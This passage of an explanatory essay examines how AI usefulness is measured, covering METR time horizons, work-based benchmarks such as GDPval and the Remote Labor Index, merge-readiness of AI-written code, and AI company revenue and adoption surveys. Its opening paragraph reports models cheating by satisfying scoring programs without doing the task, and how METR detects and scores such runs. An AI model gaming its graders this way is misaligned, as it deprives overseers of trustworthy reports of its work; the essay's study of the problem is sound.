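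A model may also cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, so METR searches the runs for cheating and has several people review the suspicious ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, METR got three different horizons depending on how it scored the cheating. Suppose a model honestly completes 50 of 100 attempts at tasks of one length, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50 percent if the cheats count as failures, 62.5 percent if the tester excludes them, and 70 percent if they count as successes. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, going from 50 to 70 percent makes the horizon about four times longer.

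The human times have also drawn criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are contrived. If the sample made every task look twice as long as it is, all horizons would be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend, and this possibility deserves more attention now that the longest tasks depend on estimates.

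### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its next version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It added tasks far longer than those in the earlier suite and some that no program can score. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons have continued to double about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the work-week figure is less reliable than the 40 minutes for o1.

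Models did worse on the tasks without automatic scoring. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on test design, where models had been clearly below it a year earlier, but METR has too few tasks without automatic scoring to establish a trend.

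### Three tests built from paid work

METR's tasks resemble work, but most don't come from paid jobs. Three other benchmarks base their tasks on paid work, and their scores differ greatly.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. The model gets the instructions and any reference files. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare its work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work or rate the two equal.

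SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, consists of 1,488 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some jobs the model writes code, which has to pass tests that imitate a user working through the whole application. In others it acts as the manager, choosing among several freelancers' proposals, and earns the money if it picks the one the real manager picked. Clients often raised the price of a job until somebody solved it, so the prices partly reflect difficulty.

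The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work, an average of more than 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that 358 freelancers supplied the projects, which are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this standard as what a paying client would accept.

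| | GDPval | SWE-Lancer | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work | Software jobs on Upwork | Completed freelance projects |
| Who or what grades | Professionals, blind | Tests, or the real manager's choice | Human evaluators |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 26.2% of coding jobs in the public part (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | About 80% of coding jobs (OpenAI models, early 2026) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

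The later GDPval and SWE-Lancer scores are OpenAI's own.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet "earned" about $400,000 of the $1 million available on the full SWE-Lancer benchmark. No client paid for its work, and the dollar values serve to weight the tasks. The total includes management tasks, where the model only had to choose a proposal and did considerably better than at writing code.

The launch scores on the Remote Labor Index are less precise than they look. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reports that Manus, an agent from a start-up of the same name, scored 2.5 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1 percent and GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent. These scores correspond to six, five and four completed projects out of 240, and the differences are too small to rank the agents. The later rise is too large to attribute to chance. Fable 5 completed about 39 projects, twice as many as Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3 percent. The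 formula used earlier for AIME gives Fable 5's score a standard error of about 2.4 points.

### Why one test gives 83 percent and another 16

RLI projects are longer than GDPval tasks, but the difference in length explains little of the gap in scores. Going from seven hours to 25 is a little under two doublings. If success fell with length as it did for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, a system that scored 83 percent at seven hours would still score about 70 percent at 25. METR's tasks are a different kind of work, so success could fall faster on RLI projects, but it would have to fall far faster to produce a score of 16 percent.

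The type of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce well. Many RLI projects require a 3D model, a video or a sound file, so an agent has to operate specialised software and judge whether the result looks or sounds right. Developers have also had fewer ways to train models for this work, because no simple program can check whether an animation looks good.

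GDPval and the RLI also hold the work to different standards. In GDPval, the model has to match one human expert, and a second, equally good expert would score 50 percent if the graders never called a tie. Graders' tastes also differ, and two human graders of the same GDPval work agreed only about 71 percent of the time. In the RLI, the standard is whether a client would accept the whole project. An architect's plans with one unusable drawing count as a failure, although a buyer might gladly pay for the rest and have a person fix the drawing.

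This makes the 16 percent score less bad than it looks, but a score that low is still not useful everywhere. By the rule for the engineer above, a buyer who tries Fable 5 on every 25-hour project gains only if checking each attempt takes less than about four hours, unless failed attempts also have some value.

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks, the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, though they have the same reservation about self-contained tasks that Burnham had about GDPval.

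### Code that passes tests but nobody would merge

SWE-Lancer, SWE-bench and most of METR's suite score code automatically. In ordinary software projects, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. METR has studied how much automatic scores differ from maintainers' decisions.

In 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human-written tests in 38 percent of cases, but METR judged none of it ready to merge. Code that passed needed about 26 minutes of human work on average, such as adding missing tests or documentation or making it readable.

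In a larger 2026 study, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, they objected to code quality and breaches of the project's conventions, and in some cases to code that did not work or broke something else.

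As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent of them. Some rejections therefore reflect the reviewer's mood or taste, and METR corrected for this before arriving at one half. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer normally would. One round of feedback might close part of the gap, but it would take a maintainer's time. Field studies of developers can test whether this extra work cancels out the time saved.

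Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after auditing 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that weren't in the description. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

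The 59.4 percent is a share of the audited problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. If the tests for those problems always rejected correct code, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most 84 percent. Any higher score would be evidence of contamination or lucky guesses about the missing details. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but dropped it too after another audit.

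Automatic grading therefore accepts some code that a maintainer would send back and rejects some that does what the customer asked. These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different problems. A developer who trains a model against such tests may teach it to guess hidden details and neglect readability.

### Measurements inside AI companies

OpenAI has tried to measure how often its agents succeed at work its researchers needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

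Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that required code for running finished models. The rate was 69 percent for communication and 58 percent for analysis, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A single time horizon for "research" would therefore not reflect the large differences between tasks of the same length, even within one company.

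Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each pair of groups turns those figures into rough time horizons. The 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are barely enough to determine a curve, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the estimates suggest that the agents improved mainly by completing more long tasks and became only slightly more dependable on short ones.

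The investor and author Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculated 80 percent horizons of about nine minutes from Google's internal data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the models' ECI scores were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the chart suggests.

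Some of this gap comes from the way METR counts human time. Its testers come to each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a contractor, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know their own code. Naam estimates that this makes a difference of up to tenfold. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then take one of METR's testers 2 hours 40 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The remaining gap is still large, and messier tasks are a plausible reason for it, since METR found that agents did worse as tasks became messier.

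METR has also begun to measure cost with its "expenditure horizon," the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took them about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500.

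Six models then tried to improve on an already highly refined version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and a model's guesses. But unlike a pass-or-fail score, the measure would show an employer when to stop paying for the agent and hire someone.

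### How much of the labour market the tests cover

All these tests cover a small part of what people do for a living. METR's tasks are mainly software work, and SWE-Lancer's are entirely so. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks to the full list of US occupations. They found that the benchmarks concentrated on programming, while most employment and most pay were in other kinds of work. A doubling of the time horizon is therefore evidence mainly about an occupation group that employs fewer than one in ten American workers.

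METR found similar exponential trends in domains outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model could have a horizon of days for coding and minutes for work with images.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of jobs. They drew more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from people experienced in those jobs. They asked whether AI masters narrow groups of tasks abruptly, like a crashing wave, or improves at many tasks at once, like a rising tide, and found little evidence of crashing waves. A curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's fits this finding, because a longer horizon then raises success a little at every task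 length.

However, Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. Their results cover many occupations but only part of each. For example, both this study and GDPval can test the part of a nurse's job that involves writing a care plan, but not the part that involves lifting a patient.

### What a finished task leaves out

Even in office work, tasks with clear instructions and a finished product are unusual. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks and often involve other people, and that it may be unclear what needs doing.

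For example, an engineer who has spent years at a company that maintains its own billing software would know about a discount that three old customers still get. Neither METR's testers nor the model would have this information. Giving the model access to old messages and documents might close some of this gap, but only where someone wrote the information down.

Instructions can also change during a project, as when the sales department decides halfway through that it wants a different discount. A benchmark normally fixes the request before the agent starts, so the agent cannot earn credit for asking whether the request still makes sense or for noticing that the customer has asked for the wrong thing.

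Most of these tests score a failed attempt as zero, the same as no attempt. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which includes that very few of the tasks penalize a mistake and few require careful use of a limited resource. At a company, sending a wrong invoice to ten thousand customers is much worse than sending none, and somebody is held responsible. An employer may therefore keep paying a person to be in charge of work that the AI usually does well.

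According to the same list, none of METR's original tasks involved interacting with other agents. The billing engineer has to agree on a release date with the people who run the payment system, and may have to persuade them to delay their own work. Researchers could build a test with simulated colleagues, but they would have to decide how reasonable the colleagues should be and what counts as a good compromise.

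## Revenue as a measure of usefulness

Companies that buy AI try it on their own work, which includes unwritten rules and changing requests that task-completion measures leave out. They then decide whether to keep paying, and an AI developer's revenue reflects many such decisions. Most of the spending on the most advanced models goes to Anthropic and OpenAI, so investors and forecasters follow these two companies' sales closely. The figures are easy to misread because the companies count sales differently and many published numbers come from a single month.

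### Run rates and booked revenue

Most of the published figures are run rates, usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic uses a more exact rule, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whom the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes:

run rate = 13 × U + 12 × S

U is what customers who pay by usage spent in the last 28 days, and S is one month's subscription income. U is multiplied by 13 because 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days, about a year. If customers spent $4 billion on usage in 28 days and $500 million on subscriptions in a month, the run rate would be 13 × $4 billion + 12 × $500 million, or $58 billion.

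Booked revenue is what a company records for a period that has ended. When sales are growing quickly, it is far lower than the latest run rate. If a company's run rate grows from $1 billion to $9 billion in a year, by the same percentage each month, the company books only about $3.6 billion that year. Anthropic's run rate grew by that amount during 2025, and the company booked just under $4.6 billion.

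Outsiders could make this comparison only after Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, in Financial Express, gives the company's booked revenue as $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4,585 million for 2025. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), in The Tech Portal, reports that an amended filing on 2 November added the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI is still private. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited results for 2025 came out through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI's quarterly figures come from people who heard them on investor calls.

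| | Run rate | Booked revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9 billion at year-end | $4.6 billion for the year |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $21 billion at year-end | $13.1 billion for the year |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $65 billion at the end of July | $17.0 billion for the quarter |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $50 billion at the end of September | $10 billion for the quarter |

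The booked figures offer a check on the run rates. Four times a quarter's revenue is roughly the run rate in the middle of that quarter, which for OpenAI gives $40 billion in mid-August. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, its revenue grew nearly 50 percent over the previous quarter. At that pace, the run rate would have reached about $49 billion by the end of September. The same calculation for Anthropic, which grew 47 percent, gives about $64 billion at the end of July. Both results are close to the run rates in the table, so the table's figures appear to reflect a single month's revenue accurately.

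Run rates are less reliable as predictions, since they multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve, and sales may keep growing or customers may leave. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the company was nearly 20 percent below its projections for the quarter.

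### Why the two companies' figures differ

Many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

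Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company, which keeps $30. Anthropic books $100 of revenue and records the $30 as an expense, which is gross reporting. OpenAI books only the $70 it receives, which is net reporting. The profit is the same either way. The choice depends on whether the cloud company sells on the developer's behalf or buys the service and resells it, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* calls the principal-versus-agent question.

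Anthropic's fees to its sales partners, mainly the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Subtracting that increase from its $16.3 billion of revenue for the half-year would leave $13.6 billion, about a sixth less.

OpenAI's figures changed even more when investors tried to calculate them the way Anthropic does. In late September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, but on 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors it was close to $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* reports that the higher figure came from OpenAI's own investors, who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that a person familiar with the matter told CNBC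 the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia.

OpenAI had two run rates for the same month, one 40 percent higher than the other. If Anthropic grew steadily through the quarter, its run rate at the end of September was about $82 billion. Anthropic would then look 64 percent larger than OpenAI on the figures each company uses, but only 17 percent larger if both were measured on a gross basis. Anyone comparing the two companies should first check whether each figure is gross.

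### The combined series since 2024

Adding the two companies' sales together also avoids mistaking customers who switch from one to the other for growth in the market. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026, Epoch AI) puts the combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The run rate grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 7.5 in the first months of 2026.

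The series mixes gross and net figures, as You and Bye note. OpenAI's booked revenue suggests that the $40 billion run rate it reportedly reached in August did not depend on converting net revenue to gross or the reverse. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion implies a run rate of about $40 billion in mid-August, provided the $10 billion is itself a net figure. However, Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* attributes the $40 billion to the same conversion that produced the $70 billion, and if that is right, the series might contain a further error. Together the two companies booked about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year, which is close to Epoch AI's total.

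Growth is slower in the newer figures. Both companies' revenue grew by just under half between the second quarter and the third. At that rate, it would multiply by nearly five in a year, which is about the pace of 2025 and well below 7.5. Anthropic's revenue had grown by more than 140 percent in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slowdown mainly to stronger competing models and users' dislike of several Claude releases, and expects faster growth in the fourth quarter.

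### What paying customers know

The strongest reason to take revenue seriously is that buyers bear the consequences when a product fails. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark, but it can't easily prepare for the private code and paperwork of thousands of customers. If an AI system's edit breaks a firm's billing software, the firm will eventually notice, even if the edit passed every automatic test, and it can then stop paying. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, treats customers' freedom to stop paying as a risk to Anthropic, which has long commitments to buy computing capacity from its suppliers. That freedom also makes continued spending a more informative measure of usefulness.

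Unlike most benchmark scores, revenue also reflects cost. A system that solves a problem for $10,000 may set a benchmark record and still find no buyers. Revenue has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as FrontierMath did.

Anthropic's filing gives some evidence that customers who try the product go on to use more of it. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. Net revenue retention compares what a company's customers from a year ago pay now with what they paid then, counting those who left as paying nothing. Anthropic's was about 900 percent, meaning that these customers' total spending had grown about ninefold. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 13 times that of a year earlier, so if the retention figure covers all customers, roughly 70 percent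 of revenue came from customers who were already paying then.

That would be hard to explain if the product had disappointed most of them. But this kind of average gives the most weight to the largest buyers. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their decisions affect the total far more than those of thousands of small firms, whose experience may be different.

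### Better models or more users

Revenue can grow because models improve or because more people start using existing models, which is called diffusion. According to You and Bye, future revenue growth depends partly on the mix of the two. Growth from better models can continue as long as the models keep improving, while diffusion usually slows after a few years because most of the likely users have already adopted the technology.

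Model improvement and diffusion are hard to separate, because a better model may start a new round of diffusion. You and Bye think this may have happened in late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coding agents became good enough for many more programmers to rely on them. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the next quarter. OpenAI's early growth is a precedent. The company earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that the company's annual revenue growth then slowed from 13.8 times to 3.2 times.

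On this reading, revenue follows a series of S-shaped curves, each rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Revenue from coding agents could now be approaching the point where it levels off. Another steep rise would then depend on models reaching a further threshold, such as managing large projects or doing most kinds of office work.

Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO in *Anthropic’s S-1*. This evidence from the filing seems to favour better models as the main cause, but customers often switch to the newest version simply because it is there, and many might have paid just as much for the old one. The figure shows that model versions have short commercial lives, but not how much of the spending would have happened without the improvements.

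Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September and stalled after GPT-6.2 got a cooler reception. OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies' models rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. The data came from OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models, so its users can probably switch more easily than most. Even so, the swing suggests that buyers respond quickly to differences in quality or price. A company's revenue therefore depends heavily on its position relative to competitors, which can worsen even as its models improve.

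### Tripling revenue for six years

At a constant threefold growth rate, the combined run rate after t years would be

R = $105 billion × 3^t

Revenue of $105 billion that triples every year would reach about $77 trillion after six years. In a similar calculation, You and Bye round threefold annual growth to tenfold every two years and get $105 trillion in 2032, about the size of the current world economy.

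You and Bye call the calculation very naive and say it isn't a reasonable forecast. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales have so far grown much more slowly, because the easy technical improvements run out and most potential customers have already bought the product. They describe a more ordinary path in which annual growth falls from threefold to twofold, then to 50 percent, and finally to between 20 and 30 percent. If revenue grew 25 percent in each of the last three years, it would reach about $1.8 trillion after six years. The two paths are identical for the first year, but by the sixth the naive calculation gives about 40 times as much revenue.

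Comparing AI revenue with the world economy also requires care because GDP is not the sum of all companies' revenue. If a law firm pays $10 for AI and includes that cost in a $100 bill to a client, the client's spending adds $100 to GDP, which already includes the $10. Adding the two companies' revenue would give $110, counting the $10 twice.

You and Bye use the extrapolation to argue that revenue growth must slow within about six years unless AI transforms the economy, and that each further tripling of revenue would bring that date closer. Patel argues in the other direction, that if AI could do everything human workers do, it would already earn trillions of dollars a year.

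Results were mixed in the first few months after August. To stay on the threefold path, the combined run rate had to reach about $151 billion by the end of November. With OpenAI still at $50 billion, Anthropic would have needed about $101 billion, 50% more than its average pace in the third quarter.

### Useful work that adds little revenue

Falling prices can hide a large increase in use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. They collected old price lists from the web and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. The researchers then fitted the equation

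ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, logit(score) is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and t is time in years. The number of interest is β₂, the yearly change in the logarithm of the price when the score stays the same. A value of −2, for example, would mean that the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, every year.

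Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models offering the best combinations of score and price, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They attributed about a threefold annual improvement to more efficient algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. The rate varied with the level of performance. On GPQA's science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. They had only 21 data points for SWE-bench Verified, too few to establish that the price had fallen at all.

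Suppose an accounting firm pays an AI company 10 cents each to process a million invoices, or $100,000. A year later the price is one cent and the firm processes ten million, so the AI company's revenue from the firm is unchanged, although its system does ten times as much work. The value of that work has probably grown less than tenfold, since the firm didn't think the additional nine million invoices were worth processing at 10 cents each.

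Revenue in the combined series grew by a factor of 4.7 in 2025. If the price of a given ability fell by a factor of five to ten, customers could have bought 23 to 47 times as much work of the same quality. The real increase was probably smaller because many customers moved to newer and more expensive models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen despite the price declines, because the newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

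Prices have continued to fall. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. Anthropic therefore earns as much as before from customers who switch only if they give the new model about two thirds more tasks.

Competition could push prices down much further. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion, and it spent $2.4 billion on computing and other direct costs to serve them. Competitors might eventually force it to charge little more than those costs for the same work. Its revenue could then fall by more than 80 percent even though its models were just as useful to customers.

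Revenue also depends on how much computing capacity a company has to sell. Anthropic states in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute". When a company cannot meet demand, its sales partly measure how many chips it could obtain, and a new data centre can raise revenue even if its models do not improve.

Finally, most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. This implies that more than a billion people use it for free each week. OpenAI has begun to earn money by showing them ads, but advertisers pay for users' attention, which may have little to do with how useful the answers are.

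### Revenue that overstates usefulness

A company can also raise its revenue by selling below cost. If someone pays $20 a month for a subscription and uses $50 worth of computing, the sale proves only that the service is worth $20 to that person. It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI is selling below cost, because PYMNTS reports that it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

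A loss of that size doesn't establish that OpenAI sells its services below cost, because much of the money may have gone into research on future models. Anthropic's filing separates research spending from the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Its customers as a group were therefore paying more than it cost to serve them. But OnlyCFO points out that models become outdated so quickly that some research spending is a cost of keeping current sales. Counting half of the research budget as a cost of sales would reduce the 85 cents to about 55.

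Revenue can overstate usefulness when the customer is another AI company. Suppose a start-up pays Anthropic $80 to use its models and charges its own customers $50, covering the difference with investors' money. Anthropic's revenue rises by $80, although the people who use the final product have shown only that it is worth $50 to them. Adding the two companies' revenues would give $130 for the same service. After removing such double counting, the research group Exponential View estimated the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

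Critics have also complained about "circular deals" between AI developers and cloud companies. For example, Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. These arrangements raise Amazon's revenue more directly than Anthropic's, because an investment does not count as a sale. They would inflate Anthropic's revenue if an investor tried to support the value of its stake by buying more Claude for its own use than it needed.

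Companies may spend money on AI before they know whether it helps. OnlyCFO doubts that most of Anthropic's customers have seen faster growth or lower costs to match their bills. Time should settle part of this question, since finance departments eventually cancel failed experiments, but few customers have been paying long enough for that to happen. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, so more than 90 percent of the spending was new within a year. If the same customers were still paying as much in 2028, that would be much better evidence that the product is worth its price.

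Some revenue comes from work that harms other people. Anthropic estimated that between 5 and 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That share of nine months' sales would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers presumably found Claude useful, but any profits they made from fraud were not a gain for the economy.

### Profit as a definition of AGI

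A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by profit. The Information reported in December 2024 that the agreement treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

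A profit threshold appeals to lawyers because accounts are easier to check than claims about intelligence. But profit has most of the weaknesses of revenue and some of its own. A company could reach $100 billion in profit with a narrow product that faced little competition, such as a search engine with advertising. If several companies had AI that could do any job, competition might leave none of them with much profit.

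Anthropic's accounts show how erratic such a test could be. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose 47 percent. The choice of accounting measure matters even more. For the first half of the year, its operating loss was $693 million and its net loss was $80.7 billion. Most of the net loss came from a $72.4 billion charge on notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Under a definition of AGI based on net profit, the company would have moved further from AGI because investors valued it more highly.

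In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A panel can examine what a system does regardless of its price or the company's accounts. Its members would still have to agree on which abilities count, which the two companies had avoided doing by using the $100 billion figure.

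## Adoption, productivity and national output

Revenue leaves out people who use AI for free, and it is a poor measure of what paying customers produce with AI. Adoption surveys count users directly. In the United States, the official figures for firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses and has new results every two weeks.

### One survey, two questions

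Until the autumn of 2025, the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. In November the bureau asked instead about AI use in any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could now answer yes. The share was 17.3 percent that month and about 18 percent at the end of the year. A chart joining the two series would show adoption nearly doubling within two months, mostly because of the change in wording.

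The wording mattered most in industries where AI rarely goes into the product itself. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the new question raised the figure for manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent, which implies a rise from about 5 to 12 percent. In professional services, such as law and consulting, the figure rose from about 23 to 33 percent.

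Growth on the new question has been steadier. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. By July it had reached 22 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on answers from the previous winter, reports that firms expected to reach that level within six months.

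Other surveys give much higher numbers for roughly the same period.

| Survey | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census business survey, December 2025 | Firms, each counted once | 18% |
| Census business supplement, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
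| Census household survey, March 2026 | Workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks | 55% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Firms, weighted by number of employees | 78% |

Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and 37 percent of these large firms use AI. They add about 0.3 percentage points to the adoption rate when every firm counts equally, but about 21 points when firms are weighted by employees.

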